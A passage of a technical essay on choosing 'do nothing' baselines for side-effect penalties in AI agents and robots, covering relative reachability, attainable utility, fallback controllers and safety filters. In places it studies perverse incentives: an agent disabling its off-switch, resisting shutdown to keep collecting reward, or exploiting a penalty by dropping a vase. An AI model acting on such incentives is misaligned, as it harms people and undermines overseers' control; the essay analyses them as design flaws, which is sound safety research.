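In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues instead gave the agent an extra reward for keeping future tasks possible, counting only tasks that would also have been possible if it had done nothing. In environments without randomness, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability. In worlds small enough to compute the reward exactly, the agent caused no side effects and no interference. A neural-network version could handle a larger world with three boxes and three coins, but the agent still caused about one side effect per episode there, compared with three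 without the extra reward.

The 2020 agent learned what the null action does from its own experience. In states where it had not yet tried the null action, it assumed the state would stay the same. This worked about as well as an exact model on boards where little moves by itself. On a robot arm, this means assuming the null action holds the arm in place, even if it actually lets the arm drop. The agent would also rarely get the experience to correct this assumption, because a learning policy with continuous commands almost never outputs exactly zero.

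Turner then applied attainable utility to SafeLife, a set of randomly generated tile levels in which the agent had to build certain patterns and leave others undisturbed. A neural network compressed each picture of the level into 16 numbers, and one random weighting of those numbers served as the only extra goal. The agent completed most levels without damage, although Turner reported some trouble with levels it had not seen in training. SafeLife is much bigger than the earlier worlds, but it also has an action that does nothing.

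### A vase in a gripper

Suppose a robot arm holds a vase above a stone floor. The vase can be in the gripper, on a nearby table, or broken. The robot can move it repeatedly between gripper and table and can break it from either place, but it can't mend it. All three states are therefore reachable from the first two, but only the broken state is reachable from the broken one. For attainable utility, define one goal per state, with a reward of 1 when the robot first reaches that state. The attainable values then equal the reachabilities. Assume that each time step is long enough for a falling vase to land.

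| Null action | Baseline | What the robot does | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero torque | broken | drops the vase | 0 | 0 |
| Zero torque | broken | keeps hold | 0 | 2/3 |
| Zero torque | broken | sets it on the table | 0 | 2/3 |
| Position hold | in the gripper | drops the vase | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Position hold | in the gripper | keeps hold | 0 | 0 |
| Position hold | in the gripper | sets it on the table | 0 | 0 |

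If the null action is zero torque, an arm with neither brakes nor gravity compensation swings down and the vase breaks. A robot that drops the vase therefore ends up in the baseline state and receives no penalty. A robot that keeps hold of it can still reach two states that are unreachable in the baseline. Attainable utility counts each as a change of 1, which averages to a penalty of 2/3 over three goals, so it favours dropping the vase. Relative reachability ignores gains, so it penalises neither holding nor dropping the vase and does nothing to protect it.

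Both measures work as intended when the null action is position hold. The robot gets a penalty of 2/3 for dropping the vase and no penalty for setting it down, because it could pick the vase up again.

Rollouts don't fix the zero-torque case, because dropping the vase still incurs no penalty. If the robot holds the vase for one step and then goes limp, the vase breaks one step later than in the baseline, so under attainable utility the penalty for holding it is only $\tfrac{2}{3}(1-\gamma)$ a step, or 0.0067 with $\gamma = 0.99$. Setting the vase on the table incurs the full penalty of 2/3 at once, because the vase then survives the arm going limp. The penalties for holding the vase forever also add up to 2/3 if the agent discounts them by the same $\gamma$.

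The length of a time step matters as well. In Turner's original formula the penalty for an action $a$ is proportional to

$$\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,a_0)\big|$$

where $a_0$ is the null action and $Q_i$ is the reward that goal $i$ could still yield if the agent takes that action for one step and then pursues the goal as well as it can. The null action lasts a single step. On the example link at 20 commands a second, one step of zero torque lowers the vase 1.2 cm, and a motor that can apply 60 N m stops the fall within another centimetre. The baseline is then an intact vase, much as under position hold, while opening the gripper for one step is enough to lose it.

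A fast control rate seems to make the choice of null action harmless only if the baseline lasts a single step. Turner found that one step was too short in the off-switch world. An agent that waited one step could still disable the switch afterwards, so disabling it immediately hardly changed what the agent could achieve. The agent behaved correctly when he compared "disable the switch, then wait four steps" with "wait five steps". On the arm, five steps last a quarter of a second, in which the limp link lowers the vase 27 cm. If there is a tabletop 20 cm below, the vase again breaks in the baseline. Lengthening the null action to catch delayed effects therefore also lets the arm fall further.

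### A car in a bend

A similar problem arises in driving. Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s through a bend with a radius of 100 m, and the null action sets the wheels straight ahead. After one second without steering, the car has covered 20 m and is

$$\sqrt{100^2+20^2}-100 \approx 2\ \text{m}$$

off its line, which puts it over the edge of a normal lane. After two seconds it is nearly 8 m off and has probably hit something.

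One control step of 50 milliseconds moves the car only 5 mm off its line, so the stepwise baseline state is almost identical to the actual state. Any sizeable penalty has to come from the rollouts, and both rollouts end in the crash. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that on a winding road the default outcome of the null action is a crash at every moment, so coffee in the car spills in the baseline too, and the agent isn't penalised for spilling it.

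Under the rollout formula, if the crash after $n$ steps wipes out every difference between the two rollouts, the penalty shrinks to a fraction $1-\gamma^n$ of its normal size. For a crash after two seconds, or 40 steps, about 33 percent of the penalty remains with a discount of 0.99 and about 4 percent with a discount of 0.999. Designers move the discount closer to 1 so that the rollouts include effects further in the future, but here that almost removes the penalty for effects in the present.

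The comparison can also go wrong in the other direction, by penalising the agent for avoiding a crash. If the designer compares the two futures at a single moment two seconds ahead, and only the baseline car goes straight, the agent's car is on the road and the baseline car is a wreck. Under attainable utility, the agent then incurs a penalty at every step. Turner accepts that the stepwise baseline can have this effect, but he blames the inaction policy in the rollouts, not the stepwise comparison, and argues that a more suitable policy would remove the problem.

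### A red light and an open door

In another of Krakovna's driving examples, the crash becomes the default only after the car accelerates. The car starts at rest on a straight road and earns a reward for reaching the far end. Further along, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. Once the car has accelerated, the null action keeps it moving at constant speed. The rollouts therefore predict the collision when the car accelerates, and the agent is penalised then, whether or not it later stops. After that, driving on adds no further penalty because hitting the pedestrian is already the default, and braking might even be penalised.

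Turner's diagnosis fits this case well. Suppose the null action is to brake at 8 m/s² and the car is travelling at 10 m/s, so it can stop in about 6 m. Setting off now incurs no penalty, because in the rollout the car stops long before the crossing. The agent is penalised when it drives on with only 6 m left, the decision that causes the collision, because from then on the car hits the pedestrian in the rollout but not in the baseline. Braking hard works as the null action on an empty road, but it can cause a collision of its own when another car is close behind.

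Changing the null action for the car's motion doesn't help with Krakovna's other example, an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase. The agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't cancel the penalty. The door would stay open whether the null action were braking, holding a pose or going limp.

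Lindner and colleagues propose that rollouts from the current state could follow the agent's own policy. An agent that jumps, for example, can't plan its landing in an inaction rollout, because the rollout assumes it does nothing after the jump. With their change, an agent that is going to close the door would not be penalised for opening it. But they keep the inaction policy for the baseline. On the bend, the agent's rollout stays on the road while the baseline rollout crashes, so attainable utility penalises the agent for steering. To avoid this, both rollouts need a policy that can drive.

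Krakovna responded by giving up the stepwise baseline. She had concluded in 2018 that it was clearly better, but by 2021 she told AXRP that it was not the right choice, because it treats every attempt by the agent to correct its own effects as a new deviation. The 2020 paper goes back to the inaction baseline from the start of the episode, in which the door was never open. To keep the agent from putting the rescued vase back on the belt, it suggests rewarding every state in which the vase is intact, instead of rewarding the rescue once. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no clear finished state, and that an agent that keeps collecting reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being shut down.

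Neither side mentions that returning to the original baseline helps with robots, because the null action then only has to make sense in the state where the episode begins. If the robot starts as a parked car or a folded arm with an empty gripper, doing nothing leaves it at rest under any of the four readings of the null action. This advantage is lost when an agent takes over a moving car from a human driver, a case Lindner and colleagues give, or when an arm starts work with a vase already in its gripper.

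They conclude that finding safe baselines for continuous control is an open problem that researchers have to solve before using these penalties there. They note that doing nothing is often safe for a cleaning robot, for example, but can be disastrous for an agent driving on a highway. Experts could write a safe policy for each task, as carmakers do for the minimal risk condition, but that takes time and isn't always feasible. Krakovna and colleagues had suggested following the road as a better baseline for the winding road, but said that such a policy is hard to define without reference to the task.

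Even with a safe null action, measuring side effects against inaction would be difficult. Lindner and colleagues point out that in chaotic surroundings almost any action leads to a future very different from the baseline, so the agent receives a large penalty for ordinary movements. The better it predicts the consequences, the more differences it finds. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the action instead of comparing two particular futures. As of 2021 they knew of no method that did so.

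### A baseline chosen because it is harmless

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps Turner's penalty but changes the role of the null action. It uses weaker AI models to supervise a stronger one. The strong model proposes several actions, and each weak model scores them. An action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and those of a baseline action. The baseline, which may vary from state to state, can be a designated "do nothing" option, the least harmful action by some measure, or the action whose scores vary least.

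The experiments use other baselines in place of literal inaction. In the programming test, the baseline is the code change the agent produced with the smallest budget, between one and four turns of work. In the text-based adventure games of the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which offer no way to do nothing, the baseline is the available move with the fewest ethical violations.

The guarantee assumes that the baseline action causes no loss in any state. This holds in the games because the loss includes only violations beyond the unavoidable minimum, so if every move harms somebody, the least harmful one has zero loss. The same method would suit a car that can no longer avoid a collision, but it requires a measure of harm for every option. Side-effect penalties were attractive because they seemed not to need such a measure.

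The guarantee also depends on what happens at high settings of the penalty weight, where the method always selects the baseline action. For a program that edits code, this means small, dull changes. A robot whose baseline action was zero torque would go limp whenever its supervisors were most worried, so the assumption of no loss would fail when the method relied on it. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that specifying a baseline can be hard in some domains. In the programming test, four choices of baseline all kept the rate of harmful changes within 1.1 percentage points of the target. This is reassuring for code, but the test did not include a baseline that had to support any weight.

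### Charging for damage instead

Another approach does without a null action altogether. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIEVERSE*, added a running estimate of damage to two household simulators. Every object, and the robot itself, starts with a health of 100 and loses some whenever it takes damage. The reward is

$$r(s_t) = R_{\text{task}}(s_t) - w\,\big(d_{\text{mech}} + d_{\text{therm}} + d_{\text{fluid}}\big)$$

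where the three terms are the mechanical, heat or cold, and liquid damage at that step, and $w$ is a weight. The mechanical term is

$$d_{\text{mech}} = \Lambda\,\max\big(\alpha F_\parallel + \beta F_\perp - E,\; 0\big)$$

$F_\parallel$ is the sum of the contact forces along the object's direction of acceleration, as in a blow, and $F_\perp$ is the sum of the remaining forces, as in squeezing. The factors $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the two sums (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty weight above). $E$ is the load the object can bear without harm, and $\Lambda$ sets how quickly damage accumulates above that load. A brittle object has a low $E$ and a high $\Lambda$.

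This reward penalises the robot when the vase hits the floor, whatever its motors would have done under a null action. Holding the vase or setting it down gently incurs no penalty. Delayed effects do not require a rollout either, because the penalty comes when the damage occurs and ordinary reinforcement learning attributes it to the earlier action.

Balaji and colleagues tested the penalty on three simulated tasks. They counted a run as safe if the robot completed the task and every object kept a health above 95. A policy trained from scratch with the penalty placed a plate safely in over 80 percent of runs, while a policy trained on the task reward alone almost never did. The penalty also raised the share of safe runs for a pre-trained policy from 20 to 100 percent when moving a cup of water, and from 13 to 33 percent when shelving a cereal box among fragile objects.

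Another test used a physical Franka arm, with commands that set the change in the hand's pose, so a command of zero meant no change. The policies in this test had not trained with the penalty but had learned by imitating demonstrations, and the safer version had learned only from demonstrations with little damage. Over two tasks with ten trials each, it behaved unsafely 15 percent of the time, against 75 percent for the other version. The result suggests that the damage estimates are realistic enough to be useful, but it doesn't test the penalty on hardware.

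The method protects only against what its formulas count as damage. In one of the 2018 grid worlds, the agent can push a box into a corner where nobody can retrieve it. The box is undamaged, so this method would not penalise the push, though relative reachability does. Someone also has to set the thresholds for each object by hand, though Balaji and colleagues think language models could do most of this work.

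Leaving out the inaction baseline also brings back the problem it was meant to solve, because the penalty applies to damage to any object, no matter who caused it. A robot that learned this way in a kitchen with a cook would lose reward each time the cook cracked an egg, so it would have a reason to keep the eggs out of the cook's reach.

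## Which physical behaviour could serve as an inaction baseline

Engineers already use several behaviours that could count as a robot doing nothing. Together with one idea from AI research, they give seven candidates for the null action:

- cutting the power;
- zero torque with gravity compensation;
- position hold;
- repeating the last command;
- a controlled move to a rest state;
- handing over to a person or to an older, simpler controller;
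- the robot never having been there, which is an imagined world and not something a robot can do.

One way to compare candidate behaviours is to ask whether each has a clear meaning in every state the robot can reach and whether it ends where the robot needs no further control. It also helps to ask whether the behaviour needs perception or skill, whether it depends on what the agent did before, and whether people can check it.

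The table shows what each candidate does to four machines in the middle of their work.

| Candidate | Arm holding a load | Walking robot | Drone in flight | Car in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut | brakes hold it, or it falls | falls or folds up | falls | rolls on without steering |
| Gravity compensation only | floats, and drifts if nudged | topples | drifts, then tips over | no equivalent, since the wheels carry the weight |
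| Position hold | stays while the power lasts | topples if only its joints hold still | hovers until the battery runs low | impossible until it has stopped |
| Last command repeated | stays or keeps moving, depending on the command type | falls within a step or two | flies on until it hits something | leaves its lane at the next bend |
| Move to a rest state | sets the load down | sits or lies down | lands | parks with the brake on |
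| Handover | a person steers it with a remote control | an older balance controller takes over, but a person can't | the pilot flies it, if the radio works | the driver takes over, if awake |
| Never there | the load is where it was before | empty floor | empty air | one car fewer on the road |

A working switch can cut a robot's power at any moment, so a power cut is available as a baseline in every state. Each of the other physical candidates is unavailable in some situations. Gravity compensation needs a correct model of the load, and a car moving at 30 m/s cannot hold its position. A robot cannot repeat its last command before it has received one. A robot halfway up a staircase may have no rest state within reach, and a handover needs someone who is ready to take control.

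Only the controlled move reliably ends in a place chosen for its safety. A machine without power also comes to rest eventually, but where it stops depends on gravity and friction. An arm or a hovering drone that holds its position has to keep its motors working indefinitely.

The controlled move also demands the most skill. The robot has to find and reach a free table, a flat patch of ground or a clear shoulder, whereas cutting the power needs no perception. A Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman under its wheels while pulling over, because its software had misjudged where she was.

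If the baseline is to repeat the last command, it depends entirely on the agent, which chose that command. When an arm is already swinging towards a vase, the baseline is to hit the vase. The other physical behaviours depend less directly on what the agent has done. For example, cutting the power is harmless when the arm is empty but can smash whatever a loaded arm is carrying, and the agent decided whether to pick anything up. Only the world without the robot is independent of the agent's past actions.

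Nobody can inspect the world without the robot. An engineer can test a power cut with a meter, a brake with a weight, and position hold by pushing the arm and measuring how far it moves. Testing a move to a rest state takes many trials, since the move has to work from any state in which it may be needed. For the world without the robot, the nearest thing to a test is to compare similar rooms with and without one. This gives an average, but it doesn't show whether a particular cup would have broken anyway.

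No candidate meets all five criteria. An arm with good brakes comes closest, because it can hold its position until the brakes have closed and then lose power, as in a category 1 stop. For a walking robot, a drone or a car, the null actions that need no skill end in a fall or a collision, and the one that ends safely requires a skill that the robot can fail to perform.

### When a default is safe

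Control theory provides a precise way to identify the states from which a default behaviour is safe. For example, the state of a cart on a frictionless track that leads to a wall consists of its distance $d$ to the wall and its speed $v$ towards it. The cart's motor can accelerate or brake at up to $a = 2$ m/s².

It is not enough to require that the cart has not yet hit the wall. A cart 1 cm away at 2 m/s meets that requirement and will crash. The useful requirement is that it can still stop:

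$$d \;\ge\; \frac{v^2}{2a} \quad\text{whenever } v > 0$$

At 2 m/s the cart needs 1 m to stop. The states in which it has enough room to stop, together with those in which it stands still or moves away from the wall, form a controlled invariant set, which means that from every state in the set some allowed input keeps the machine in it. If the cart has exactly enough room and brakes fully, its distance to the wall and its stopping distance both shrink at rate $v$, its current speed. It therefore always has exactly enough room until it comes to rest just in front of the wall, where zero force keeps it.

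The definition requires only that some input works, and doing nothing may not be that input. If the null action is zero force, a cart 5 m from a wall and moving towards it at 2 m/s hits it after 2.5 seconds, although it could have stopped in a fifth of that distance. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter term, calling a set forward invariant under a particular policy if a machine that follows the policy never leaves the set. A null action is a safe default in a set of harmless states if that set is forward invariant under it. For zero force, the set contains only carts that stand still or move away from the wall, while for "brake, then stand still" it contains every cart that can still stop.

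Kim and colleagues also define which states a backup policy can rescue. Let $C$ be the states without harm and $S_0$ a smaller set in which the machine can remain, such as standing still. The recoverable set of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathcal R^{\pi}(T;S_0)=\{x\in C:\ \varphi^{\pi}_t(x)\in C \text{ for all } t\le T,\ \ \varphi^{\pi}_T(x)\in S_0\}$$

where $\varphi^{\pi}_t(x)$ is the state the machine reaches after time $t$ if it starts at $x$ and follows $\pi$. In words, the policy must bring the machine into $S_0$ within the time $T$ without doing harm on the way. The choice of $T$ matters. With $T = 1$ second, the cart can recover only from speeds up to 2 m/s, even if the wall is 100 m away. A longer $T$ enlarges the recoverable set, but the computer then has to predict further ahead.

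Under this definition, a backup policy must keep the machine in $S_0$ once it is there and bring it back from all states close to $S_0$. The second condition rules out gravity compensation alone, because a nudged arm drifts away, and it also rules out frozen joints on a humanoid. Position hold on an arm meets both conditions.

The set $S_0$ need not be a rest state. For an aeroplane, it could be steady flight at a safe height, which requires continuous control. A safe default in the control theorist's sense may therefore keep the motors running until the fuel runs out.

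### States that no action can save

Outside the largest controlled invariant set, no choice of actions can keep the robot safe. LaValle's *The region of inevitable collision* (2020), a textbook section on motion planning, gives the example of a robotic vehicle 2 m from a large wall and heading for it at 100 km/h. It hits the wall in less than a tenth of a second, and braking at 8 m/s² it would need 48 m to stop. The region of inevitable collision contains all states from which the machine will hit something whatever it does. For the cart, it is every state in which $d$ is less than $v^2/2a$, so doubling the speed extends the region four times as far from the wall.

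In more complicated surroundings, the region is hard to find. LaValle imagines a small aeroplane flying into a cave with a network of corridors. Once inside, the plane may have no way to avoid a crash, so the region covers the whole cave and any state from which the plane can't avoid entering it. He writes that there is no practical way to determine accurately whether a state belongs to the region.

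Stopping may not keep a robot safe when obstacles are moving. *Inevitable collision states* sets out that concept for robots and accounts for the motion of obstacles as well as the robot's own. A stopped robot can still be in such a state, since a lorry may be about to hit it. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* computes approximations of the states from which a robot can stay safe, and finds that safety can be guaranteed forever only in special cases. In *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, Althoff, Althoff and colleagues note that a robot in a crowd has to stop and wait too often if it strictly avoids every possible inevitable collision, so they let it accept a certain probability of collision. A weaker guarantee, passive motion safety, ensures only that the robot will be at rest when a collision happens. That can be reasonable for a robot arm in a workshop,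 but a car stopped on a motorway is a hazard.

The region of inevitable collision also explains when the penalty falls in the red-light example from the previous section. With hard braking as the null action, the penalty falls on the step when the car enters the region and can no longer stop. With a null action that is worse at avoiding harm, the crash becomes the default outcome earlier, while the car could still have stopped.

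### A simple controller behind a complicated one

Aircraft engineers have long had a version of the "older controller" candidate. In 2001, Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described it as a way to use software that nobody can fully verify. Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation, which Sha supervised, describes the resulting Simplex architecture as combining two algorithms to keep the safety of one and gain the features of the other.

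*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with sorting programs. Bubble sort is slow but easy to prove correct. A faster, more complicated program may contain errors. The system runs the fast program, checks whether its output is in order, and falls back on bubble sort if the output is wrong or late. Because the fast program can rearrange the items but not change them, the result is always correct.

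There is often no way to tell whether a command to a physical machine is correct, but a monitor can predict whether the command would take the machine beyond the states that the simple controller can handle. If it might, the monitor rejects the command. Otherwise it lets the complicated controller's command through. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has its own complicated controller and a second one based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which by then had been in use for over 25 years. While the complicated controller is in use, the 777 should stay within the states from which the older laws could take over.

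The architecture also has to protect the simple controller from faults in the complicated one and give it enough time to act. Many robots lack this protection because the damping mode that should lower a humanoid gently often runs in the same software as the walking program. Physical damage can also cause a controller that works on a healthy robot to fail. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) therefore added a monitor for uncertainty and a fallback controller designed to tolerate some physical and software failures.

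Kim and colleagues compare three newer methods that check the backup while the machine is running. In model predictive shielding, a program predicts what would happen if the machine followed its main policy for one more control step and then switched to the backup. If the predicted motion ends safely, the main policy keeps control. Otherwise the backup takes over. A second method, called gatekeeper, also tries later switching times and picks the latest safe one. The third, based on control barrier functions, changes the main policy's command only as much as needed to keep the backup available.

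All three can intervene unnecessarily, because their safety checks depend mainly on what the backup could do. Suppose a car at 20 m/s plans to steer round a parked lorry, and its backup is to brake in its lane at 8 m/s², which takes 25 m. At 20 steps a second, shielding makes it brake about 26 m before the lorry, although the planned swerve is safe. Gatekeeper lets the car pass, because it could follow its plan for two seconds and then brake on the empty road beyond the lorry. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper never overrides the main policy where shielding would not. Their experiments are limited to simulations with moving points and obstacles.

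*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) includes an experiment with a single robot whose backup is to stop. The filter draws many candidate command sequences, each of which brings the robot to a complete halt by the end of the planning period, and then adds a command that keeps it halted. This backup combines two of the candidates in the table, a controlled move followed by position hold. The planning period has to be longer than the robot needs to stop at full braking. A robot that drives at 1.5 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s² would need more than 1.5 seconds, or 30 steps at 20 Hz. The guarantee covers all later steps only if the filter finds nothing to correct at the first one, so it does not apply to a robot switched on too close to a wall.

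A jet can't stop in flight, but a backup controller could supply its default behaviour. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) puts a safety filter on the VISTA F-16, a research version of the fighter, and blends the commands of a human or AI operator with those of a backup controller. Far inside the safe set, the operator flies the plane. The backup gains influence towards the edge and has full control once the plane reaches it. Blending avoids a sudden switch, but it leaves no single moment at which the agent stops acting and the default begins. A penalty that compares the agent's behaviour with the default would have to compute separately what the backup alone would have done.

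Backups can also use learned perception. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), the backup policy must work from observations such as camera images. The paper also counts a mid-action collision as a failure, even if the action ends in a harmless state. A check that looks only at the end of a long chunk of motions would miss such a collision.

A fallback controller has clear advantages as an inaction baseline, because it already has to work in the states the machine visits and engineers already test it. Its weakness is that the agent is not penalised for any harm the fallback would also do. If the car's fallback always parks on the pavement, an agent that parks on the pavement receives no penalty.

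### Baselines from AI research

AI researchers have suggested three ways to avoid choosing a motor command.

Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal compares the world with one in which nobody ever switched the AI on. In that world the robot's arm doesn't have to hold anything, so gravity isn't a problem. Lindner and colleagues point out that this world differs slightly from one in which the agent is present and takes no action, since an agent's presence alone can influence its surroundings. People may walk around a motionless robot, or leave a job undone because they expect the robot to do it.

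Even on a board of squares with a "stay" action, an agent that always does nothing can leave people much worse off than no agent at all. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes the world with one rule for each action an agent can take and a separate rule for what happens when nobody deploys an agent. Its example is a board of 48 by 48 squares, some better for people than others. Without an agent, human activity moves the state towards the best square in most steps. The expected value of that future is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good state in which people have already put the world and 3.7 from the improvements they will go on to make. If an agent takes the "stay" action forever, the improvements stop and the value is only 4.1.

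Marklund and colleagues use the no-agent value as the line between beneficial and harmful performance. They measure how bad a harmful result is by how far it falls from that line towards the value of a future unrelated to human preferences, which is zero on this board. The agent that always stays put falls 47 percent of the way. This figure depends on the simplification that a deployed agent replaces human activity entirely. A robot that blocks the only workbench comes close to doing that, but one that stands in a cupboard doesn't.

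The never-switched-on world has other problems. Naiff and Goel (2023) review it in *Low-impact agency*, together with the starting-state and stepwise baselines, and note that the agent has to reason about a past that didn't happen. This baseline also allows offsetting, which can be useful soon after a change, as with the open front door. But reversing a change from years ago can do serious harm, because other people have since made decisions that rely on it. A warehouse that has worked with a robot for five years has shelves, staff and contracts that would not exist without the robot.

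Turner proposed training a deliberately simple policy to represent what normally happens, and using it in place of inaction at every step. For a car, this policy might keep to the lane at a steady distance from the car in front. The baseline would then no longer include a crash on a bend, and it is meaningful in any state similar to the training data.

Using a policy trained to behave normally as the baseline requires someone to decide what counts as normal and to supply data or a reward for each task. That is much of the work that side-effect penalties were meant to save. If the policy tailgates, the agent can tailgate without penalty. If the policy is very good, the agent is penalised for small departures that hurt nobody. Marklund and colleagues raise a related objection to a definition of reward hacking that compares an agent with a freely chosen reference policy. An agent that does worse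 than the reference has not necessarily done harm, because the reference may be good. An untrained policy that acts at random is no better as a baseline. Marklund and colleagues expect that random moves in Minecraft would change very little, but note that elsewhere they could be disastrous. On an arm without gravity compensation, random torques drop the load.

Vanessa Kosoy proposed using a human as the reference. In her setting, as Marklund and colleagues describe it, the agent can at every step either act itself or leave the decision to a person, and the baseline is the expected result of always leaving it to the person. A person can drive round a bend, unlike an inert machine, and usually knows what the task is for, unlike a trained policy.

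However, the person must be there and able to do the job. Nobody can balance a humanoid by sending it 53 joint targets 50 times a second, so the human could only choose among larger actions such as "sit down", which a controller would have to carry out. Handing over also takes time. The UN rules for automated lane keeping give the driver at least 10 seconds. A car at 130 km/h covers 360 m in that time, and it needs another null action in the meantime. People also make mistakes. Sha gives a patient who controls her own morphine pump as an example of a component that nobody can verify. His design protects the patient from her own commands, whereas Kosoy's baseline would treat her choices as the standard.

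An agent could also hand over control too late. If it drives at 100 km/h to within 2 m of a wall and then gives the wheel to a person, the person crashes. A baseline that starts at the handover would attribute none of this to the agent. A baseline in which the person drives the whole trip would attribute the crash to the agent.

### One baseline for three uses

Depending on what the robot has already done, a single behaviour may or may not be able to serve as the safe default, the baseline for measuring impact and the baseline for judging responsibility.

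An arm stands folded next to a table, with its brakes closed and its gripper empty. A crate of glassware on the table stays where it is if the power goes out, if the arm holds its position, if it repeats its last target angle, or if it had never been installed. Any of these can serve as the safe default. One baseline is enough here because, if the agent pushes the crate off the table, all of them give the same measure of its impact and imply that the crate would be intact without the push.

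If the agent is holding the crate over an aisle where people walk, the safe default has to be something the arm can do now, using its sensor readings. A good choice is to hold position for a few seconds, then set the crate down somewhere free. The world in which the arm was never installed can't serve as this default, because no torque can put the crate back on the table at once.

For measuring impact, position hold has the merit that dropping the crate counts as a change. But the held crate also blocks the aisle, and under this baseline there is no penalty for that, however long it lasts. If the baseline is to set the crate down, and the fallback controller would have put it on somebody's laptop, the agent can crush the laptop without penalty. If the baseline is the world without the arm, the drop, the blocked aisle and the crushed laptop all count as changes. So does the move the agent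 was supposed to make, though under relative reachability the penalty for it is small as long as the agent can still put the crate back.

Responsibility depends on how the crate got into the gripper. Suppose the arm lifted it from a table and then a brake slips. Without the arm, the crate would not have fallen, so this baseline sensibly traces the fall to the arm's action and gives the people who built and ran it some responsibility. If the baseline is cutting the power to an arm without brakes, the comparison gives the opposite answer, because the crate falls in the baseline too.

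But suppose the crate was sliding off a shelf above a worker, the arm caught it, and the agent then opened the gripper while she was still underneath. Without the arm, the crate would have hit her, so by that comparison the agent has done nothing wrong. Compared with position hold, it has dropped a crate on her. Many people would choose position hold as the baseline, though McMahan's rule might class a motor that stops supplying torque as merely allowing the fall. If a colleague would have caught the crate but stepped back because the arm had it, nobody would have been hurt without the arm, but working that out requires knowing what the colleague would have done. Bennett's count of possible movements doesn't require that knowledge, but its result depends on the type of command the arm takes.

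The three purposes therefore need different information. A safe default should depend only on the present state, because a controller that takes over after a fault may have no reliable record of what came before. Judging responsibility and measuring impact both require information about the past. Without it, an agent can create a situation in which doing nothing leads to harm, then do nothing without the impact measure counting that harm.

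A workable division would use a tested fallback controller as the safe default and measure impact from the last time the robot was in a rest state with nothing in its gripper. It would compare the current state of the world with what would have happened if the robot had stayed in that rest state until now. The arm's crate would still be on the table, and a robotaxi would still be parked in its depot. Like a baseline from the start of the episode, this one doesn't need a motor command that represents doing nothing. The same comparison is a reasonable starting point for judging responsibility, and people can add what they know about catches, handovers and colleagues who stepped back.

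Using the robot's last rest state as the baseline also has problems. After an hour of driving, someone has to estimate how that hour of traffic would have gone without the car. Each return to rest also resets the comparison, so a laptop that the arm crushed in one round of work becomes part of the baseline for the next. The designer has to penalize the damage before the reset, including damage that happens later, such as a vase that the wind knocks over after the robot has parked with the front door still open. A system that takes over a moving car has no rest state to go back to, so the most natural comparison is with what would have happened if the driver had kept control.
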